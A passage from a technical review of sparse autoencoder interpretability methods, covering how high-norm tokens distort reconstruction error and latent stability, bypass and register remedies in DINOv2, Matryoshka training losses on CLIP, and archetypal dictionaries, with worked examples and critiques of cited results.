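An SAE usually reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, because most of the loss depends on it. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

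If the total error is 1% and $w = 0.9$, the SAE misses 0.01/0.1, or 10%, of the variance outside the direction. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary that explained 99.96% of all variance missed 33% of the variance outside the direction.

The ranking problem arises because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Two atoms at 60 degrees on either side of $v$ add up to it exactly:

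$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_1 + d_2 = v.$$

To reconstruct a signal $a\,v$, both latents activate with strength $a$, and their sideways parts cancel. A second training run may learn a pair with a different sideways direction $u'$, at right angles to $u$. This pair reconstructs the signal equally well, but each of its atoms has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each atom from the first run. Infinitely many other pairs would also work, as would a single latent whose atom is $v$.

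Setting one latent of the pair to zero also removes the cancellation. Three quarters of the resulting squared error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no signal. The model's loss may rise sharply, so the latent looks important even though much of the effect comes from the lost cancellation.

Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance as the rise in the model's loss when they set that latent to zero. They counted a latent as matched if another run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The effect was absent in two Gemma models, where $w$ was 0.78 and 0.70. General disagreement between runs also has other causes, which the work on archetypal SAEs addresses.

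An L1 penalty largely avoids the problem because it favours one aligned latent, which needs a total activation of only $a$, over the pair above, which needs $2a$. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with less than a 1% change in L0 or reconstruction error. Comparisons of reconstruction error therefore miss this advantage of L1.

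### Removing the direction before training

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, called bypass, has three steps:

1. Compute the average activation $\mu$ and the direction of greatest variance $v$ from a sample of activations.
2. Subtract $\mu$ and the component along $v$ from every activation, and train the SAE on the rest.
3. Add both back to the SAE's output.

If $r$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the rest, the full reconstruction is

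$$\hat{x} = \mu + r + \big(v \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\,v.$$

This requires one extra number per token. The encoder still receives the component that its attention steps depend on, and the SAE no longer has to use latents to represent it. In the affected language models, the share of matched latents in the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

With an existing dictionary, a user can leave some latents out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose atoms had a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with $v$, and obtained similar match rates without retraining.

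### The test on DINOv2

Delisle and Tan ran their image experiments on the base size of DINOv2, with and without registers. They used 512 training images and 128 test images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small photographs in 100 classes. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the patch tokens after layer 8, leaving out the CLS and register tokens. Each SAE had 6,144 latents and an L0 of 32, and they trained it for 10,000 steps with each of three seeds.

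They also tested bypass with a random direction as a control. To add a register to the ordinary DINOv2 without retraining it, they used the method of Jiang and colleagues, which redirects the activations of the neurons that produce the high-norm vectors to an extra token. They did this with either two or 50 neurons.

| Condition | $w$ | Longest vector / median | Total FVU | FVU outside | Median best cosine | Matched atoms |
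|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.343 | 0.395 | 28.8% |
| Bypass of a random direction | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 28.5% |
| Bypass of the dominant direction | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.419 | 16.6% |
| Added register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 18.6 | 0.085 | 0.349 | 0.453 | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 13.8% |
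| Trained registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.479 | 15.9% |

By total FVU, the dictionary for the encoder with trained registers is more than 30 times worse than the one for ordinary DINOv2. Outside the dominant direction, their FVUs are much closer, at 0.44 and 0.34 respectively. High-norm tokens may still explain part of this gap. Their vectors are not perfectly parallel, so their components outside the dominant direction can inflate the remaining variance, and a few latents may be enough to reconstruct those components.

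Bypass helped DINOv2 much less than it helped the most affected language models. It lowered the error outside the dominant direction $v$ by about 3%, and the share of matched atoms fell from 28.8% to 16.6%, even though the median similarity rose slightly. The share may have fallen because many atoms in the ordinary dictionary contain a large component of $v$ and match for that reason alone. Removing $v$ from both atoms of each matched pair and comparing what remains would test this. Delisle and Tan did that for two language models but do not report it for DINOv2. They also did not rank the image latents by importance, so their main claim about unstable important latents remains untested on images.

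The test is also very small, with only 512 images, or 131,072 patches. At the default batch size of 4,096, each patch appears in training about 310 times. The SAEs may have partly memorised these patches, which makes the match rates hard to generalise. CIFAR-100 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so each patch in a 16 by 16 grid covers two by two original pixels. This makes neighbouring patches unusually similar, and high-norm tokens tend to appear where neighbouring patches are similar, so $w$ could be quite different on ordinary photographs.

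This test is small, but it is enough to show that the problem exists in an image encoder. The relation between total FVU and FVU outside the direction is arithmetic, so it holds for any images, and the fall in $w$ from 96% to 4% with registers is far too large to be due to sampling. The test cannot show how strong the effect is at other layers or in larger encoders, or whether bypass is worth using on a full-size image dictionary.

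### Separate dictionaries for registers and high-norm patches

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained SAEs on layer 8 tokens from the small DINOv2 encoders with and without registers, using ImageNet images. They trained one SAE only on registers, another only on high-norm patches, and two on all tokens, one for each encoder. The methods section describes a ReLU with an L1 penalty, but a figure lists TopK with an L0 of 6 for every run.

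The SAE trained on all tokens of the register model explained the most variance, 0.809 (an FVU of 0.191). The two SAEs trained only on special tokens reconstructed their inputs poorly. Their cosine similarity was about 0.63, an angle of about 51 degrees, which was lower than the similarity for the SAEs trained on all tokens.

Varma and colleagues classed the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms as high-norm, copying the share that Darcet and colleagues measured in the largest model. This rule always selects some patches, even if none has an unusually large norm. The low cosine similarity casts doubt on the selection, because vectors that all point in nearly the same direction should be very easy to reconstruct. Without the distribution of norms at layer 8, it is unclear whether the small model has true high-norm tokens there.

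A language model described each latent based on the image patches that activated it most strongly. Register latents seemed to represent high-level concepts, while latents from high-norm patches seemed to represent texture and background. But if the high-norm patches lie in the background, as they do in larger models, images of them will show background regardless of what information the tokens carry. The descriptions therefore don't show whether a latent reflects a token's content or its location.

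The researchers also set the five most active latents to zero and measured how much the encoder's later representation changed. Its cosine similarity to the original dropped by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches. Removing the five least active register latents instead caused almost as large a drop, 47.05%. If those five were among the six active latents, the two sets share at least four latents. If they were inactive, removing them changed nothing, and the drop came from replacing the registers with a poor reconstruction. Either way, the experiment shows that the encoder is sensitive to this intervention on its registers, but not that particular register latents matter.

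Varma and colleagues offer another explanation, that the encoder tolerates losing one register but not two. Replacing one register with its average had almost no effect, while replacing a second caused a drop of about 0.50. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues, who replaced all four in the small model and saw accuracy fall only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The two projects measured different things, and accuracy may stay high even when the patch tokens change a lot, but there is no direct comparison.

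### What to do with these tokens

The simplest option is to use an encoder with registers, if one exists, and train the SAE only on its patch tokens. Registers do not harm DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, and in the test above they removed the dominant direction almost completely. For other encoders, a register can be added without retraining. Jiang and colleagues found that this left the ImageNet accuracy of two CLIP models unchanged, at 71.3% and 76.4%. Redirecting too few neurons leaves much of the problem in place, as the result with two neurons shows.

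Keeping every token is riskier, because the registers can have very large norms. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all 261 tokens per image from the base DINOv2 with registers. If one of those tokens had 57 times the norm of the others, its direction would account for about 93% of the variance by the formula above. Keeping registers makes sense when the aim is to study them, but the trainer should then rescale the activations or report the error separately for each kind of token.

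Dropping high-norm patches from training works if the user also drops them from later analysis. Delisle and Tan tried this on GPT-2, excluding tokens from the training data if their norm was more than ten times the median. The resulting SAE reconstructed the remaining tokens about as accurately as the standard one, but its FVU on all tokens was 3.5, much worse than always predicting the mean. In an image, dropping these patches leaves a few holes in a latent's map, but this is a small loss because their tokens hold little information about what the patches show. The cutoff should be based on the norms at the chosen layer, because dropping a fixed percentage removes ordinary patches when none have unusually high norms.

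A separate dictionary for these tokens keeps their information but has much less data to learn from. Six high-norm patches per image give about 7.7 million tokens in one pass over ImageNet, fewer than the usual window of 10 million for detecting dead latents.

Normalisation can also reduce the problem, depending on the method. Subtracting the average activation removes whatever all tokens share, which helps with encoders such as the masked autoencoder that Sun and colleagues examined, where one coordinate was large in every token. It does little about a few patches with very high norms. Dividing all activations by the same number, as Varma and colleagues did, also does little about these patches, because the ratios between norms stay the same. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes the successor to DINOv2, likewise distinguishes outliers in single coordinates from outliers in single patches.

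If the trainer scales each centred activation to length 1, as Stevens and colleagues did, six nearly parallel vectors among 256 can account for only about 2% of the total squared length. The trainer should store the original lengths so that the reconstruction can go back into the encoder at the right scale. On language models, this scaling barely changed the error outside the dominant direction for GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but a closely related method raised that error from 0.32 to 0.47 for Qwen. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the comparison on images, so it's unclear whether scaling to unit length or using the bypass works better for an encoder without registers.

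Users can compare published dictionaries more fairly without retraining them. They can measure $w$ on a sample of the same activations and divide the reported FVU by $1-w$. This works if the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction well and the reported FVU was computed on activations at their original scale.

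## Matryoshka dictionaries for CLIP

Two different training methods are named after Matryoshka dolls, the nested Russian dolls. Both add up several reconstruction losses, each using more latents than the one before, to learn a dictionary that ranges from general concepts to fine details. In the MSAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues, each loss uses the latents that are most active on the current image. In the other method, each loss uses the latents at the front of the dictionary, however active they are. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described this second method on the AI Alignment Forum in 2024, as did Noa Nabeshima in a separate post. It is called Matryoshka BatchTopK when combined with the BatchTopK rule.

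Writers often confuse the two methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues treat the front-of-dictionary method as the same idea as their own. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains with the front-of-dictionary loss but credits it to Zaigrajew and colleagues. A LessWrong walkthrough, *how matryoshka sparse autoencoders recover feature*, abbreviates the front-of-dictionary method as MSAE. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which method a dictionary used.

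### The two losses

The MSAE loss runs over a rising series of values $k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h$, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSAE}} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \,\big\| x - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}_{k_j}(z) \big\|_2^2 .$$

For each $k_j$, the SAE keeps the $k_j$ largest activations and reconstructs the input using only those. Uniform weighting sets all the weights $\alpha_j$ equal, while reverse weighting gives smaller values of $k$ more weight. This loss extends the two-value version that Gao and colleagues used to stop TopK dictionaries from overfitting to one $k$.

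The Matryoshka BatchTopK loss runs over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nested}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{1:m} \big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $z_{1:m}$ keeps the activations of the first $m$ latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK selects the active latents before this truncation, so some parts of the dictionary may contribute many latents to a given image and others none.

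The nested loss targets two problems that get worse as dictionaries grow. In feature splitting, a general latent breaks up into several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a narrow latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, if the atom for blue jays already includes the direction for "bird", the SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving "bird" inactive on blue jays. Under the nested loss, the first portion of the dictionary has to reconstruct the blue jay without help from later latents, so training favors keeping "bird" active.

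### One photograph through both losses

In a small example, a dictionary has four latents whose atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A photograph of a blue jay on a lawn activates "bird" at 2, "vehicle" at 0, "blue feathers" at 3 and "lawn" at 1, which reconstructs its embedding exactly. With these atoms, the error is the sum of the squared activations left out. The MSAE uses $k$ = 1, 2 and 4, and the nested portions contain the first 1, 2 and 4 latents.

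| Step | MSAE keeps | Error | Nested loss keeps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue feathers | 4 + 1 = 5 | bird | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| 2 | blue feathers, bird | 1 | bird, vehicle | 10 |
| 3 | all four | 0 | all four | 0 |
| Sum | | 6 | | 20 |

With reverse weights of 3, 2 and 1, the MSAE total would be 17.

If "bird" and "blue feathers" swap places in the dictionary, the nested loss for this photograph falls from 20 to 10, because the strongest latent now comes first. The MSAE loss stays at 6, because it depends only on the activations, not on their positions.

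An MSAE therefore has no fixed levels. A "blue feathers" latent may be the first one kept for an image of a blue jay and the fortieth for a street scene with a blue jay in one corner. Only the nested loss assigns each latent permanently to a level, so the question of whether early latents are more general than later ones applies only to dictionaries trained with that loss.

### The MSAE experiment

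Zaigrajew and colleagues trained Matryoshka sparse autoencoders (MSAEs) on CLIP's pooled image embeddings. According to file names listed in the model card, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, the training set had 2,905,936 images from CC3M. For CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embedding has 768 numbers, expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 produce dictionaries of 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents. The researchers compared both MSAE weightings with ReLU and TopK dictionaries.

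The $k$ values in these runs start at 64, so the SAE was never trained to summarise an image with only a handful of latents, which is where one would most expect general concepts to appear.

At expansion factor 8, the two MSAE weightings had 4 and 22 dead latents on the training set, compared with 335 for TopK at $k = 64$. This is probably because MSAE's larger values of $k$ let many more latents take part in a reconstruction and receive a gradient. The ReLU dictionaries had no dead latents, so MSAE has an advantage only over TopK here.

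Zaigrajew and colleagues also report a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity than the older methods, with an FVU below 0.1 at about 80% zeros. But at that sparsity, more latents are active than the embedding has dimensions. On ImageNet, for example, an MSAE with 6,144 latents has 82.9% zeros, or about 1,050 active latents. The average latent is active on 17% of images, far too many for most latents to represent something as specific as a blue jay.

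The TopK results have a different problem. A dictionary that keeps 64 of 6,144 latents should have 99.0% zeros, but Zaigrajew and colleagues report 95.0%, or about 307 active latents. They do not state how they evaluated these dictionaries, but they do say that an SAE can drop the TopK step after training and use every positive activation. Their results on text suggest that they did this for the TopK baselines too. On caption embeddings, the dictionary with $k = 64$ had only 71.5% zeros, or about 1,750 active latents, which would be impossible if the TopK step were still applied.

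For the CFM results, Wittenmayer and colleagues applied the same metrics to dictionaries of 8,192 latents with the rule switched on. With $k = 64$, the expected share of zeros is 99.2%, and they measured 99.1%.

If the TopK step was disabled, the comparison favours the MSAE, because a TopK dictionary is trained for a single $k$ and an MSAE for a range of values. Without that step, the TopK baseline also loses its sparsity, which is its main attraction. A fairer test would compare the two dictionaries' errors with 64 latents kept in each, then with 256.

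### Nested dictionaries on CLIP's CLS token

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared BatchTopK dictionaries with and without the nested loss more directly. They used the CLIP ViT-L/14 model that takes 336 × 336 pixel images. The dictionaries were trained on CLS tokens after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and on the final image embedding. Both kinds used $k = 20$ and expansion factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64. The nested portions held the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the latents, with each step adding about twice as many as the one before. Training lasted 100,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or about 320 passes over ImageNet.

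To measure how focused a latent is, the researchers compare the images that activate it. Let $s_{ab}$ be the cosine similarity of images $a$ and $b$ according to DINOv2, and let $w_a$ be the latent's activation on image $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{a \neq b} w_a w_b\, s_{ab}}{\sum_{a \neq b} w_a w_b}.$$

The printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a latent that responds only to koalas would score almost zero, but one such latent scores 0.9, so the reported scores are presumably weighted averages. In a study with 71 people and 1,000 pairs of latents, the latent that most people judged more focused also had the higher score 79% of the time.

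The table gives the results for the final embedding.

| Expansion factor | FVU, flat | FVU, nested | Mean score, flat | Mean score, nested | Best score, flat | Best score, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
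| 16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nested dictionaries reconstruct slightly worse than flat ones at every width, but their latents are more focused up to an expansion factor of 16. Pach and colleagues emphasise the highest score of any single latent, which is a weak basis for comparison. A latent that activates on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one. The mean score is more informative, and the nested dictionaries lead by at most 0.04 on it. At layer 23 and expansion factor 64, the flat dictionary has the higher mean, 0.17 compared with 0.12.

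The advantage also depends on which encoder is used to measure the similarity of the images. With CLIP ViT-B, the mean scores of the two methods on the final embedding never differ by more than 0.02. The same is true for dictionaries trained on the final layer of SigLIP.

Sparsity matters far more than nesting. Lowering $k$ from 50 to 1 in a nested dictionary raised the mean score from 0.07 to 0.37, but it also raised the FVU from 0.25 to 0.69. The researchers give the dictionary's expansion factor as 16, but its figures at $k = 20$ exactly match those for expansion factor 1, so the label is probably wrong.

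Part of the sparsity effect comes from the score itself. For a latent that is active on many images, the score averages over many dissimilar image pairs, so it tends to be low even if the latent represents one clear but broad concept. The score is therefore unsuitable for judging general latents, which the nested loss should produce.

### Levels and the iNaturalist taxonomy

To compare the levels of a nested dictionary with a biological hierarchy, Pach and colleagues trained one with 1,536 latents on embeddings of photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife collection labelled by species. They chose nested portions of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the first five ranks of the iNaturalist taxonomy.

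For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest taxonomic rank that each pair of images shared. On their scale, a pair that shares only a kingdom has a depth of 1, and a pair from the same family has a depth of at least 5. The latent's depth is the average over all pairs.

| Level | Latents added | Corresponding rank and depth | Average depth | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
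| 0 | 3 | kingdom, 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 13 | phylum, 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 53 | class, 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 290 | order, 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1,177 | family, 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

In one version of their abstract, Pach and colleagues write that the hierarchy aligns well with the taxonomy. The conference version omits this claim, and the numbers support only a much weaker one. Average depth falls from level 0 to level 1, but level 0 has only three latents, so its average means little. From level 1 to level 4, average depth rises by 1.14 ranks, compared with three in the taxonomy, and most of that rise comes in a single step.

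Using only the 16 top images may hide part of the hierarchy. A latent for all birds could activate most strongly on 16 photographs of gulls and so appear to be a gull latent. Sampling images across the latent's whole range of activations would give a better estimate of its breadth.

The comparison also lacks a control. Pach and colleagues could have sorted the latents of a flat dictionary by how often they activate, split the list into groups of 3, 16, 69 and so on, and calculated the same depths. If depth rose just as much, the taxonomy result would come from common latents tending to be broad, rather than from the nested loss.

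### The CFM recipe

Wittenmayer and colleagues train their concept foundation model (CFM) with the nested loss on patches, so that each latent can be located in the image. The patch features from their encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, are noisy, so they clean them with an existing method, CLIP-DINOiser, which replaces each patch's vector with an average over similar patches in the same image. The similarity measure comes from DINO, which separates objects well. A small convolutional layer learns to predict this similarity from CLIP's tokens, using 1,000 ImageNet images, so DINO doesn't have to run after training.

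The rest of the recipe is as follows:

- The input is a cleaned patch vector of 512 numbers, in the space that CLIP shares with text.
- The dictionary has 8,192 latents (an expansion factor of 16) in six groups of roughly 65, 245, 490, 980, 1,970 and 4,440.
- BatchTopK keeps 12 latents per patch on average.
- The auxiliary loss has its usual weight of 1/32 and the usual window of 10 million tokens for dead latents.
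- The training images come from CC12M, a web collection of captioned pictures, and provide about 2 billion patches. Training makes three passes with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001.
- Each batch contains 16,268 patches from 83 images.

The last setting could be improved. Such a batch is equivalent to only about 800 independent patches, according to the earlier formula for correlated patches with a correlation of 0.1. The cleaning step makes patches within an image more alike, so the real number may be lower.

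Training ended with an FVU of about 0.27 and fewer than 10 dead latents. The low dead latent count is encouraging because *SynthSAEBench* found many dead latents in Matryoshka dictionaries at a similar L0 on artificial data. However, the count may be sensitive to $k$ and dictionary size. Versions trained on ImageNet had 6 dead latents at $k = 12$ but 1,266 at $k = 6$, and doubling the dictionary to about 16,000 latents at $k = 12$ left 472 dead.

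Wittenmayer and colleagues also changed one part of the recipe at a time. The table compares five versions, all trained on ImageNet. Segmentation is the average overlap between predicted and true regions on eight benchmarks. Part consistency measures how reliably a latent covers the same annotated part of an object in different images. The C² score uses DINOv2 features to measure whether a latent's active regions show similar things.

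| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Part consistency | C² score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 78.8% | 41.4% | 15.4 | 0.561 |
| Flat BatchTopK | 78.9% | 41.1% | 14.6 | 0.567 |
| Flat TopK | 78.7% | 41.3% | 14.3 | 0.543 |
| Flat with L1 penalty | 77.4% | 41.3% | 2.8 | 0.315 |
| No cleaning of patches | 77.7% | 28.3% | 11.8 | 0.442 |

Cleaning the patches and avoiding the L1 penalty affect these scores a lot, but the nested loss barely changes them. Someone who only wants well-located latents could therefore use plain BatchTopK. The reason to use the nested loss in CFM is the hierarchy.

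### Building a graph of parents and children

CFM does not read its hierarchy off the six groups. Wittenmayer and colleagues build it after training, from the latents that activate together on the same patches. If $A_{jp}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on patch $p$, they compute

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\; i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\; j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

and make $i$ a parent of $j$ if $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75. Suppose a "wheel" latent activates on three patches with strengths 4, 3 and 1, and a "car" latent is active on the first two. Then $C$ is 7/8, or 0.875, so "car" becomes a parent of "wheel". The reverse value is low, because most patches of a car show no wheel. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at the resulting graphs and picking the lowest value that avoided spurious children.

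The graph includes several kinds of relation. "Alloy wheels" is under "motor car" as a part, while "military vehicle" is under both "motor car", as a type, and "military service". "Solar panel" and "charging" are under "electricity" and share its subject but no visual pattern. An edge therefore means that one latent rarely activates without the other, which is a broader relation than category membership.

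Most people in a user study rated the linked pairs as mostly or fully related. To test the direction of the links, the researchers showed 1,000 pairs to GPT-5.5. It judged both latents consistent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent and child in 376 of those. The direction matched the graph in 300 of these 376 pairs, or 80%, well above the 50% expected by chance. This figure excludes the other 624 pairs, for which there was no verdict on direction.

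### Hierarchy or frequency?

The nested loss would put latents in a definite order even if the concepts had no hierarchy at all. Suppose again that the atoms are at right angles, that latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and that its mean squared activation there is $s_i^2$. Including the latent in one more nested portion then lowers the average loss by

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = p_i\, s_i^2 .$$

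The nested loss is lowest when the latents with the largest values come first, where a latent's value is how often it is active times its squared strength. If "bird" is active on 10% of tokens with strength 2, its value is 0.4. "Blue feathers", active on 1% with strength 3, has a value of 0.09 and comes later, as a hierarchy would require. But "lawn", active on 20% with strength 1.5, has a value of 0.45 and comes before "bird", even though it is not a broader category that includes birds. Real atoms are not all orthogonal, and training also changes what the latents represent, so the nested loss may do more than sort latents by value. Evidence of hierarchy has to show an effect beyond this sorting.

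Much of the published evidence does not rule out that the latents are simply sorted by frequency. Wittenmayer and colleagues note that activation frequency correlates with the groups in CFM, as sorting alone would predict. The rise in depth on iNaturalist would also be expected if common latents came first.

Zaigrajew and colleagues offer progressive recovery as evidence that an MSAE's latents form a hierarchy, meaning that reconstruction improves steadily as the user keeps more latents. This property is useful for choosing the sparsity later. However, principal components have it too, and later components are not considered special cases of earlier ones.

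The direction of the links in CFM's graph also follows largely from frequency. If all activations had the same strength, $C_{ij}$ would be the number of patches that activate both latents divided by the number that activate $j$. $C_{ij}$ could then be larger than $C_{ji}$ only if latent $i$ were active on more patches than latent $j$. The 80% agreement with GPT-5.5 therefore mainly shows that, of two overlapping latents, the more common one is usually the more general. The overlap itself is better evidence, because two unrelated latents would reach 0.75 only if the parent were active on about three quarters of all patches, which is rare in a dictionary that uses 12 of 8,192 latents at a time.

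CFM names latents by comparing their atoms with CLIP's embeddings of words. The atom of a "baked potato" latent was closest to "Inspiron", a brand of computer, but adding the atom of its parent, "potatoes", gave the correct match. The child's atom apparently stores only what distinguishes a baked potato from potatoes in general, as the nested loss should encourage. However, adding the atoms of latents that activate together always brings the sum closer to the real activation, so the same step could improve names in a flat dictionary too.

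Wittenmayer and colleagues write that flat TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries cannot provide semantic hierarchies. But their graph method never uses the Matryoshka groups, so it would run unchanged on a flat dictionary, and their comparison of training methods does not include this test. If the nested loss prevents absorption, a Matryoshka dictionary should have more links than a flat one with the same width and L0, because the "bird" latent would stay active on blue jays. A second test would compare early and late latents that activate equally often, to see whether the early ones still cover a wider range of species or objects. Images with annotated concepts would allow a more direct test. Matching pursuit takes a different approach to hierarchy, choosing latents one after another.

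## Archetypal dictionaries and the dispute over their stability

The Matryoshka losses can order latents, but a second training run may still find different ones. This is a problem for anyone who treats a latent as a discovery about the encoder, because a latent for rabbit ears that appears in only one run may reflect the random seed more than the encoder. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed building every atom from real activations and reported a large gain in stability on DINOv2. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the gain came from starting every run at the same point.

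### Measuring agreement between two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 1,203 in another. To measure stability, a program pairs the atoms of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. If $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the atoms of the two runs, all of length 1, then

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

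where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the $n$ atoms. A score of 1 means that both runs found the same atoms.

Suppose the first run finds atoms A1 and A2, which lie in one plane at 30° and 80°, and A3, which is at right angles to that plane. The second run finds B1 and B2 in the same plane, at 50° and 0°, and B3, which is at right angles to all the others. The cosine similarities are:

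| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, so the stability is (0.87 + 0.87 + 0)/3 = 0.58. Pairing the two most similar atoms, A1 and B1, would leave A2 with B2 and give an average of 0.37.

A measure that needs less computation compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if two atoms share a neighbour. In the example, it gives 0.60. The choice of measure matters little on real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two methods selected nearly the same matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

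Very different sets of atoms can have the same average stability. The 0.58 above comes from two similar atoms and one with no counterpart, but three atoms that were each about 55° from their match would score the same. *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), an article by Fel and colleagues about their method, describes a stability of 0.4 or 0.5 as replacing almost half of the concepts, which is one possibility. But the score would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60° from its match, and then perhaps none would keep its meaning. Reporting the share of atoms above a cutoff, as Delisle and Tan did with 0.7, would help separate the two cases. The realistic minimum score is also above zero, because with 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 by chance.

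The printed definition also lets an atom match the exact opposite of another atom. This is too loose for an SAE. Its activations are never negative, so opposite atoms can stand for opposite things, such as white shirts and black shirts.

### How much two runs differ

Fel and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary four times on DINOv2, changing only the seed. Each dictionary had 2,000 latents and an L0 of about 200. Stability was 0.542 for TopK, 0.539 for JumpReLU and 0.710 for a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect. In one example, the second most important latent for rabbits had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

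Dictionaries for language models also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents appeared in runs with different seeds. They also found L1 dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, which agrees with the DINOv2 scores and with the fact that an L1 penalty tends to discourage pairs of atoms that partly cancel. But Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more stable on language models. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

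According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to reappear across seeds, while rare ones vary a lot. Instability may therefore matter less to a user who needs only common concepts than to one looking for unusual ones.

Older methods of dictionary learning were much more stable in the DINOv2 test. Two variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the data as a product of two constrained matrices, scored 0.925 and 0.933 for stability, but they explained only 67% and 55% of the variance, compared with almost 90% for TopK. Fel and colleagues set out to combine the stability of these methods with the reconstruction quality of an SAE.

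### Building atoms from activations

Archetypal SAEs build on archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. It describes each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, and each archetype as a weighted average of data points. An archetypal SAE keeps only the second constraint, requiring each dictionary atom to be a weighted average of data points. The encoder and the sparsity rule can stay as they are.

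In the basic version, the dictionary is

$$D = WA.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation of one token, and each row of $D$ is an atom. The weights in $W$ are never negative, and each row sums to 1. Suppose there are three activations, (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 produce the atom (2.5, 1.75). All possible weighted averages fill the triangle between the three points, which is called their convex hull.

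This version is too large to train. One pass over ImageNet gives about 250 million DINOv2 patch tokens, so a dictionary with 2,000 latents would need 500 billion weights. Fel and colleagues instead summarise the data with k-means, which groups the tokens into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, the centroid. With 32,000 centroids in a matrix $C$, the dictionary becomes $D = WC$ and needs only 64 million weights. The centroids stay fixed while training adjusts $W$. Each training step sets negative weights to zero and rescales every row of $W$ to sum to 1. K-means worked better than the four other ways of choosing the points that they tested, including methods that look for outliers.

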